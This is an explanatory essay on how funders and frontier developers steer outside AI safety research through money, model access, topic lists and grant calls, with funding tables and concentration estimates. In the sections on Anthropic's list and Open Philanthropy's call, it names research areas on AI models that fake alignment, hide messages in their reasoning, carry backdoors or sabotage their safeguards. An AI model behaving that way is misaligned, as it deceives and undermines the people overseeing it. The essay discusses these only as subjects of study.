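# The power of AI developers and funders to set the agenda of outside AI safety research

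## Who pays for AI safety research outside the AI companies

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Much of it is technical, such as measuring what a model can do, examining its internals for clues to how it reaches its answers, and designing safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. The rest concerns law, policy and institutions. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in total in 2022.

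Some AI safety research takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside research is the work of academics, nonprofit organisations and independent researchers whom no frontier developer employs. Nobody gives these researchers orders, but they depend on others for funding and for permission to use the models they want to study. Critics argue that those who control funding and access have thereby gained agenda-setting power, the ability to change which questions others study without commanding them or altering their findings.

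### What outsiders need from others

The clearest shortage outside the AI companies is pay. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in AI safety. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding this research, so most of the nonprofits turn to donors who worry about the risks of advanced AI. Those donors very often have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and took up AI risk early.

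Computing power costs even more. Transformer estimated that training a frontier model in 2025 took over 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and hundreds of millions of dollars. Few outsiders want to train one, but even testing a finished model has become expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

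Money alone does not secure access to the models. Developers choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios. Some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limit.

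Companies differ in how much access they give outside researchers to their models. In mid-2025 DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI published the weights of their frontier models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone with enough hardware could study them without asking permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared this with the practice of companies that keep their best models closed. Google DeepMind and xAI had released the weights of only their lesser models. OpenAI sold a service that let customers train its models further. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research.

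A mid-2026 LessWrong essay, *Model access for third parties*, calls the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can use the "model access gap". It attributes the gap mainly to companies withholding their strongest models altogether, but also to later release, safeguards that refuse certain requests, price, and the lack of tools for adapting a model to a task. Researchers who replied disagreed about the safeguards. One had found Anthropic's Fable model unusable for work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, even with toy models. Another did similar work with no trouble. A third drew a distinction that matters particularly for safety work, between using a model as an assistant, which requires only its answers, and studying it, which requires retraining it and inspecting its internals.

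### The funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it changed its name, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to AI safety and other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded.

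The other funders differ in size and in how they make decisions. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the advice of part-time evaluators to distribute money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports mostly academic work. Macroscopic, in Switzerland, and the Astralis Foundation, in Britain and Sweden, find most of their grantees themselves.

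The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's programme on what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he named four areas for the programme: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

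Smaller funds also pay for safety research. Several are regranting funds, which let individuals or panels decide who receives other people's money. Manifund gives individuals budgets and publishes every proposal, while Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, uses a panel of evaluators. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, and BlueDot Impact gives quick grants to people entering the field. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund began in September 2026 with a €50 million pledge from a German investor.

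Governments also pay for outside research, though seldom alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of about £27 million. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute, and 60 projects won grants. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the fund (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), and the institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences as backers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA have set up *AI Forge*, a programme for research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control and robustness. Its stated purpose is national security.

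Frontier developers have also given money jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropies, backed an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund appears to be winding down.

That last judgement comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of how much each funder gives. The figures below are from its update of 1 November 2026. "General applications" means that researchers may propose a project without waiting for an invitation or a call for proposals on a set theme.

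| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No, only calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
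| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

These numbers are rough. Manifund describes many of them as best guesses from public information, and some have changed a lot. The expected figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The same money can also appear twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund.

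The totals also include money for things other than research, such as policy work, training courses, events and career grants. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its focus areas, including animal welfare. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines two of its public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post by the head of Coefficient Giving's work on those two subjects, gives a narrower count of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, covering technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field). It puts expected funding for 2026 at over $1 billion.

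The table leaves out government programmes and everything the frontier developers spend on their own safety teams. Zaremba calls this internal spending substantial but gives no sum, so the table can't show how outside research compares in size with research inside the companies. It does show, fairly reliably, the funding's order of magnitude, its steep rise from 2025 to 2026, and that Coefficient Giving gave more in 2025 than all the other funders in the table combined.

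Little of the rise comes from new donors. The mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The November edition adds Astralis and the GTR fund, which changes this only slightly.

### Lists, calls and headhunting

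Developers and funders let outsiders know what they want in three main ways.

A recommendation list is a published list of research problems that its writers would like others to work on, without offering funding. One example is Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. The company's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe open problems they thought important and grouped the answers by topic, including how to measure whether a model is aligned, how to monitor a model that might be hostile, and how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. The team called the result a "tasting menu" and said that it was neither coordinating nor supporting work on these problems. It also said openly that it chose problems by asking what research done today "AI developers will find useful" for making their future systems safe.

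In a grant call, or request for proposals, a funder publicly invites applications for funding on named topics. The best-known example in this field is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from early 2025, which offered roughly $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked the eight it was most eager to support. It also marked three for which it would set a high bar, and advised applicants to choose a different area if they could. These were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and wholly new approaches to aligning systems far smarter than people. Proposals outside the 21 areas could still win money but had lower priority. Applicants began with a 300-word statement of interest, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its choice of areas was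 "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim to have found the most important ones.

In active grantmaking, the funder decides what should exist and then recruits someone to do it, instead of choosing among applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post from late 2025, describes how the funder works out a project that would fill a gap, headhunts a founder, and persuades that person to take the money and build it, adapting the plan to the founder's strengths and views. Coefficient Giving says it does this because good applications never arrive for most of the work it would like to see. The approach takes far more staff time than judging applications and renewals, which the post calls "passive grantmaking", and Coefficient Giving was hiring so that it could do much more active grantmaking.

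In practice, funders mix these methods. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, resembles a grant call in that anyone may offer to start a new organisation and the funder publishes a list of initiatives it wants. But Coefficient Giving is also sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. It can move quickly once it has found a founder. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

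Funders don't report how much they give by each route, so the table gives only a partial answer. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, out of roughly $1.85 billion for the whole list. The others issue calls, advise donors or look for grantees themselves. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. Apart from Project Tailwind, its open calls in November 2026 were for training, events and similar support, not technical research.

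### The charges

The complaints about this arrangement come down to three charges.

The charge of homogenisation is that outside researchers who look to the same few lists and funders become more alike in their questions, methods and assumptions than the evidence justifies. On this view, research "coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely", as Transformer put it.

One criticism is that outside researchers end up serving frontier developers, by working on problems whose solutions help those companies improve their products and by learning the skills the companies hire for.

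Critics say that favoured topics crowd out other work by drawing away money, people and attention, so that this work never gets done, especially if it challenges the views of the funders or developers.

Each charge combines questions that need separate evidence: whether a funder has the power to redirect a field, whether it has changed what outside researchers study, and whether the change has made the field worse. A funder with that power may leave the field much as it was, because the researchers would have picked the same topics anyway. Where a funder did change what people study, the new topics may be better than the old ones.

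## How a list of topics or a grant call steers research

All three charges assume agenda-setting power, meaning power over what other people study. A funder can use this power without altering or suppressing any results, unlike a drug company that buries an unfavourable trial. Each paper may be honest and correct, so the usual checks on sponsored research, such as declaring who paid for it, don't reveal a problem.

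Persuasion is also different from power over the agenda. A researcher who changes topic because they find Anthropic's case for studying some problem convincing has responded to an argument. A rough test of whether the argument was enough is to ask if the researcher would still have switched after reading the same words on the blog of somebody with no money, jobs or models to offer. If not, the switch came from the author's position.

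Sometimes a funder makes a choice that researchers already wanted someone to make. Researchers who study the insides of models test their methods on different tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered to pay for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that would make comparison easier. If researchers all want a common benchmark and don't much mind which, they lose nothing when a funder picks one. Anthropic likewise presented its list as an answer to demand, saying its staff often met researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks but struggled to find work that developers could use.

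A funder or company can argue for a topic, coordinate researchers and put pressure on them in a single document. If researchers later change what they study, it is therefore rarely clear which of these caused the change.

### Five channels

Money is the most obvious way to steer research. Suppose a researcher can apply for a grant for only one of two projects, which cost the same and can't happen without a grant. The project on the funder's list has a 30% chance of being funded, while the researcher's own idea, which isn't on the list, has a 10% chance. The researcher should then apply for their own project only if they think it is more than three times as valuable as the listed one. If they think it is twice as valuable, they will sensibly apply for the listed project, even though they still think their own is better and the funder never rejected it.

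The list has less influence on a researcher who could do some of the preferred work without a grant. Let *f* be the fraction of the preferred project's value that the researcher could get unfunded, perhaps by doing a smaller version on a university salary. The researcher should apply for the preferred project if it is worth more than 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.2*f*) times as much as the listed one. That threshold is 3 if the researcher could get none of the value without a grant, 1.5 if they could get half, and 1 if they could get all of it, in which case the list makes no difference to the choice. The same call can therefore change what a researcher who depends on grants works on without affecting a tenured professor's choice.

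The example assumes that researchers can apply for funding for the project they prefer, but a narrow call excludes projects outside its topics. The AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers back, invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, and 11 grantees then shared more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

A list can also signal what employers value. A doctoral student choosing between two thesis topics might reasonably pick the one that staff at a leading AI company have publicly described as important, because the student expects an interviewer to care. This can happen even if the company provides no money and does not intend to influence the choice.

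Access to models and computing power determines which questions researchers can study. If a company won't let a researcher retrain its best model or look inside it, projects that require that access can't start. Funders have a milder influence, by making some research easier to do. Open Philanthropy offered money for research expenses such as paid use of frontier models and rented computing, and expected to decide some of these requests faster than others. This suits experiments that researchers could start soon.

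Anticipatory conformity means choosing or softening work in advance to suit what researchers think a funder or employer wants. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own motivations for funding the field. In its *Request for Proposals*, a separate call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving wrote that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve an applicant's odds. It added that it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from those of most of its staff. An applicant could believe that reassurance or decide that agreeing is safer. Anticipatory conformity is hard to measure because unwritten proposals, unlike rejected ones, leave no record. For the same reason, it is difficult to refute a critic who blames it for some gap in the field.

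Selection effects don't require anyone to choose differently. As another illustration, take a field in which two methods are equally common, with 100 researchers using each. Funders prefer the first method, so the number of people using it grows by 20% a year, while the number using the second grows by 5%. After ten years about 619 people use the first method and 163 the second. The first method's share is

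1.2¹⁰ / (1.2¹⁰ + 1.05¹⁰) ≈ 79%.

Nobody in this example changed their mind, and the same growth rates would give the first method 79% of the field even if it were the worse one. A newcomer might still mistake that share for a consensus based on the evidence. Critics could also be misled, because a falling share doesn't by itself show that any work was lost. The second method lost more than half its share of the field while gaining 63 researchers.

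### Anthropic's list

Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions has no budget or application form, so it relies on persuasion and on signalling the company's interests to job-seekers. The company's Alignment Science team wrote that it would like to see progress in many of these directions but lacked the capacity to invest in them itself. This somewhat weakens the charge that such lists make research more uniform, since publicising work the company isn't doing may spread effort more widely.

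Some entries fit that reading. Anthropic has its own team working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to decode the algorithms inside a model. In the list, it referred readers to that team's blog and argued that there was ample space for other approaches to understanding what a model is "thinking". It described faithfulness, or whether a model's written reasoning reflects the reasoning it actually used, as important but underexplored. It also proposed looking for inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one doesn't, a problem it believed nobody had studied.

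Anthropic opened the list with a narrower question, about what developers would find useful. A finding could matter a great deal without being useful to them. Strong evidence that nobody can make a certain kind of system safe would be more useful to a legislature than to the company building it. The same is true of a safer design that no company would adopt because it costs too much.

Particular problems also reflect the developer's point of view. Anthropic described a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in laboratory tests, and asked, "What could we do to feel comfortable widely deploying such a model?" Someone outside the company might have asked whether anyone should deploy it. The two questions call for much of the same research, because a regulator can learn about as much as a developer from a reliable test of how a model will behave. The framing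 probably matters less for measurement than for problems whose answers are useful only to someone who has already decided to build the system.

It is unknown how much the list changed research. Most of its problems were not new, and the team cited papers from 2022 to 2024 on monitoring, supervision, honesty and resistance to attack. Any later growth in these subjects might have come from the list or from whatever had produced the earlier papers. To separate the two, someone would have to compare the growth in research on the listed problems with the growth on equally promising problems that Anthropic left off.

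### Open Philanthropy's stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy sorted the 21 research areas in its grant call into five groups. It put a star on its favourites and a dagger on those it held to a high bar.

| Group of research areas | Starred | Unmarked | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 1 | 5 | 1 |
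| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In adversarial machine learning, one team tries to make a model or its safeguards fail and another tries to prevent it. The four starred areas there were:

- finding inputs that lead a model to pursue goals its developer tried to rule out
- control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if the AI systems behind them were trying to sabotage their developers
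- planting hidden faults, called backdoors, in models to see whether safety training removes them
- finding alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the attacks that have worked against it.

Two more starred areas concerned deception, in which models pretend to be aligned during training or hide messages in their written reasoning. The last two involved using a model's internals, either for practical tasks or to estimate how often the model would do something rare and harmful. Almost all of this is experimental work on the kind of language model that companies already sell.

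Open Philanthropy shaped proposals in more detail through a companion guide, *TAIS RFP*. Work on harmful inputs had to look for cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not cases where it simply blunders. Studies of backdoors had to assume an attacker with full control of the model's weights. Anyone proposing a more transparent kind of model eventually had to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small existing model. The guide also recommended answering questions about today's models by experiment rather than mathematics or theory wherever possible, but it allowed theoretical work on questions that experiments could not answer.

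Advice this detailed can reach people who never apply, though the evidence here is a single anecdote. In the discussion under *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a post by Jake Mendel, a member of the funder's technical team, one reader reported using the call to get people thinking about which experiments they wanted to run, or which skills they would need to run them.

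Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for discouraging applicants from the three areas marked with a dagger. First, it wrote that transparent model designs and conceptual work each historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that "moonshots", its name for wholly new approaches to alignment, had failed to make clear progress. Second, it acknowledged that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones in all three areas.

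If an area is intractable, a funder that steers researchers elsewhere saves them years of wasted work. If the funder's staff can't judge the proposals, the dagger reflects who works there, and good ideas in that area lose out for reasons unrelated to their merit. Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight it gave each reason, and much of the disagreement over whether the call steered researchers well is about that weighting.

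Open Philanthropy's call narrowed researchers' options in some areas but widened them in others. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was extremely far from certain that current research directions would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. For moonshots, it offered planning grants of three or six months so that applicants could develop an idea before asking for more. In one unmarked area, it asked for ways to find the concepts a model represents that went beyond sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied method. It also pointed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute.

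### What the call paid for

Open Philanthropy's call closed on 15 April 2025. A later version of its *Request for Proposals* page shows that the form stayed open until 15 July for applicants the funder had asked to revise and resubmit. The funder also accepted other late submissions, but held them to a high standard.

In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) credited the call with helping to more than triple the funder's total giving to technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants. He gave no separate total for the call and no breakdown by research area. One grant from the call, listed on the Good Ventures website, gave the nonprofit Redwood Research $1.1 million to collaborate with outside researchers on projects related to the call.

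These sources show that funding rose steeply, but not which areas received it, so they can't show whether the stars and daggers changed the mix of research. Even the rise has more than one explanation. Mendel noted that the technical team had roughly tripled both its headcount and its grants over the year, and the chief executive's letter also mentions a faster approval process.

He wrote that the funder acted because, by early 2025, better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, and the main obstacles to progress had become shortages of funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. A researcher who thinks the field still lacks the right paradigm would disagree, and would probably have starred different topics.

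### From open calls to recruiting founders

In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its six-subject grant call on AI governance, which it had once hoped to keep open indefinitely. It said it wanted its staff to spend more time identifying and addressing critical gaps. It expected to open more governance calls but had not decided when. Its technical call had closed in 2025, on its original deadline.

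This was part of the funder's move towards active grantmaking, in which the funder often supplies the first version of the idea. In an open call, even a detailed one, the applicant still writes the proposal.

Mendel wrote that grantmakers "don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them." He spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising people, or steering applicants towards more ambitious or better targeted projects. When a researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment, Mendel encouraged him to plan something more ambitious. This led to a $1 million grant to Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, who went on to found a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Both told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

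Because so much of the work is done in conversation, a lot depends on who the grantmakers are. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three in late 2025. In an advertisement for more, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the funder told candidates that grantmakers have "an outsized influence on the field" and that the job includes "setting incentives for the entire field". It also said it expected to rely heavily on their personal views, often about entire research agendas. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those subjects much less well.

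A critic who had spoken with Coefficient Giving three times commented on Mendel's post that the funder was capable of paying for the work favoured by people with strong theories about the hardest parts of alignment. The critic thought it mostly didn't because most of its grantmakers did not share those theories. Mendel wrote that when the team neglects something, the likely reason is too little time to think about it or too little expertise to tell good proposals from bad. The critic and the funder's own staff therefore largely agree on why some work goes unfunded, though they may well disagree about how valuable that work is.

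Grantmakers draw on outside views. The funder Coefficient Giving offers placements through the training programme MATS. According to MATS's page *Coefficient Giving*, a trainee might help draft a section of a future call, which usually involves a long literature review and asking many outsiders for their opinions. Trainees might also interview outside experts about possible projects and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. If the gaps they find are real, active grantmaking could make the field more varied than relying on unsolicited applications would.

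By September 2026, individual funding decisions had become much larger. Coefficient Giving had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant exceeds the funder's total giving to technical AI safety in 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

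Its chief executive had warned of this in his March letter, where he described the trap of the "strategic funder", which believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He compared this with the funder's older habit of backing anything that did enough good per dollar, whatever strategy it served, which left more room for what grantees knew and the funder didn't. He wanted to keep some of both approaches.

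### How far money moves scientists in other fields

Medical research offers a better measure of how much money influences which topics scientists study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds projects that scientists propose themselves but also issues calls on chosen subjects. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), written for the London School of Economics, Myers said these calls each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children or therapies for opioid abuse.

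His data covered 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, the scientists who applied to these and other NIH programmes, and their publications before and after applying. He could compare the subject of a call with each scientist's existing work, and see how much money it took to attract scientists whose work was less related. His model of who applies also allowed for strategic behavior, since a scientist's chance of winning depends on who else applies. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* explains that he grouped applications by funding institute, review panel and year so that he could compare similar ones.

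Myers found that getting a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money "in expectation", meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. According to an earlier draft's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a shift of that size qualitatively small.

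He also found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, and in the published version he concluded that this might more than make up for the extra cost. In the draft, he had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. Both conclusions concern how much science a grant produces and leave open whether the NIH chose the right topics.

AI safety differs from medicine in ways that make steering easier. If its researchers were as hard to move as these scientists, Open Philanthropy's call could not have changed much, because $40 million spread evenly over 21 areas comes to about $1.9 million for each, slightly less than a typical NIH call. But nearly two-thirds of the people working full-time in AI safety in 2025 had arrived since 2022, and newcomers have no laboratory to refit and no long publication record tied to one method. Open Philanthropy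 sought them out, encouraging applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics. The field is also small. The $157 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical work in 2025 comes to about $260,000 for each of the 600 or so technical workers, though they did not share it equally.

Myers's results therefore suggest that a grant call in AI safety will rarely convert established researchers and will mostly steer people who have not yet settled on a subject. Topics would then grow at different speeds, as in the illustration with two growth rates. With the whole field growing by about 40% a year, a modest difference in where newcomers go could change its composition within a few years.

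The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this kind of selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). In their model, scientists use different methods, some of which happen to make a company's product look better than it is. The company funds scientists whose methods already favour its product, and they can then run more experiments. Because the scientific community rewards productivity, those scientists become more prominent and newcomers tend to adopt their methods. The community can end up with the wrong answer even though the company has bribed nobody and every scientist has reported honestly.

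Holman and Bruner drew on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats, which the drugs did very well. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths. Holman and Bruner also warned that adding independent funders might make things worse without further safeguards. If those funders reward strong track records, they will favour scientists whose records company money helped to build.

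Parts of the model fit AI safety well. Researchers use many different methods, and funders reward past success. Open Philanthropy required a strong track record from anyone proposing a moonshot, and Coefficient Giving has since expanded its grants to established organisations such as Redwood Research. The model's account of bias is harder to apply. A drug company gains from one particular answer, whereas a philanthropic funder that prefers experiments on current AI models has no product to sell and may be right that researchers learn more from such experiments. Its preference would mislead the field only if the favoured methods tended to err in a particular direction.

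The model also describes scientists trying to answer the same question, while a list or a call mostly changes which questions people ask. The model therefore applies most directly where researchers use rival methods to answer one question, such as whether an AI system is safe to release. If the tests that attract the most money were also the most likely to pass a dangerous system, selection could falsely reassure the field even if no one skewed a result.

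## How concentrated the funding is, and whether more funders would help

People who call AI safety funding concentrated can mean that there are few funders, that one funder is far larger than the rest, or that the funders think alike. Each problem would need a different remedy. If twenty funders of equal size had all hired from the same circle, none of them could dominate the field, but all twenty might still reject the same unfashionable idea.

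AI safety research has many funders. Manifund lists 13 in its funding table and describes 12 others that it leaves out of the table, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its Trace database, which goes back to 2003, covers more than 700 funders. But counting funders gives a donor of $5,000 the same weight as a donor of $500 million.

### The largest funder's share

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025, or 72%. The remaining 28% could come from one strong rival or from fifty small funds, and these are quite different situations. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes account of this. To compute it, square each funder's share and add up the squares. The result is 1 if a single funder gives everything and close to 0 if many small funders give equal amounts. For 2025, from the largest funder to the smallest:

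0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score. Here are both years:

| Measure | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the table | $566M | $1,852M |
| Largest funder's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

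For comparison, the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18. Philanthropy isn't a market in the same sense, since a foundation can't profit by paying researchers less, but a large share of the funding does give it influence.

The 2025 result holds up under less favorable assumptions. No figure for that year is available for the Astralis Foundation, but it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million is counted as 2025 funding, and Coefficient Giving's narrower total of $351 million is used for its own giving, Coefficient Giving still provided 65% of the funding.

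The fall in concentration in 2026 is less certain because it rests on forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview account for more than half of what funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give, and by 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. If it gives only the $130 million it has described, and Longview only matches the $75 million it directed to all causes in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the index 0.41. Forecasts in this field have been both too high and too low. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund forecast at most $28 million for its main 2026 round, then recommended $63 million.

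Counting the money by donor instead of by organisation changes the totals little. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both to Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion raises the share from 54% to 56%. The overlap matters more to an applicant who turned to the Survival and Flourishing Fund as an alternative to Coefficient Giving, since Moskovitz is paying for 46% of that round.

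NVIDIA, which is not in the table, has committed computing power it values at $250 million over five years to safety and security research in Britain. Another $100 million a year from NVIDIA, governments and other sources outside the table would lower the largest share for 2026 to 51%.

The people who decide on grants are about as concentrated as the money. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has 75 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, out of about 140 at all 13 funders. Staff numbers are a cruder measure than funding, because they include a portion of Coefficient Giving's support staff and leave out the part-time evaluators that some smaller funds rely on.

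A dominant funder, as defined here, is also one that nobody else could replace for most grantees. If Coefficient Giving had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to fill the gap. The largest grantees' funding would be the hardest to replace. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is about as much per year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. Its $160 million for Resolution is more than any other funder expects to give in all of 2026, except the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. Smaller projects have more funders to apply to, although a researcher who needs $50,000 can't count on getting it from any of them.

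### Which topics get the money

A field with one dominant funder can still have varied research if that funder spreads its money widely. Evidence on whether this happens is poor and mostly old. With two months of 2024 left, Open Philanthropy's public grants database listed about $28 million in technical AI safety grants for the year. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves, made up 68% of that. Excluding them, technical funding was about 80% below its 2022 level. Much of the evaluation money came from a single grant call for language model benchmarks, so one call could greatly change what a year's funding went to.

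However, a member of the funder's staff pointed out at the time that the database did not yet include some grants the funder had already approved. Coefficient Giving later put its technical giving for 2024 at $46 million. If both totals cover the same kinds of grants, the database was missing $18 million. Evaluations would then have received between about 40% of the year's money (if none of the missing grants were for evaluations) and about 80% (if all of them were).

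The choice of categories matters as much as the missing grants. The 2024 count sorted most grants by their names alone. It classed interpretability, control, robustness and theory as direct safety work, and evaluations, training and forecasting as indirect work whose benefits come later. Under those categories, most of the money went to indirect work. The staff member objected that evidence of what a model can do makes companies and governments more willing to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones. Someone who accepts this could count evaluations as direct work and conclude from the same grants that most of the money went to direct work. Training programmes raise a similar problem, because Open Philanthropy paid for many of them from a separate budget that the count left out.

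Even when people agree on what each grant is for, broad categories make spending look more concentrated. If Open Philanthropy had divided its 2025 call equally among the 21 research areas, the Herfindahl index by area would be 1/21, or about 0.05. Measured by the five groups into which the funder sorted those areas, it would be about 0.24, because one group has seven areas and two groups have only two each. A critic who put all experiments on language models into a single category would get an even higher number. An index of topics therefore means little unless there is a reason for its categories, such as the different assumptions that the research depends on.

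There appears to be no comparable count of Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 or 2026, but its own totals allow a rough comparison. If its two sets of figures use the same definitions, technical research rose from 27% of the money it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Funding for technical research would then have grown faster than the rest, but the totals don't show which kind of technical research grew.

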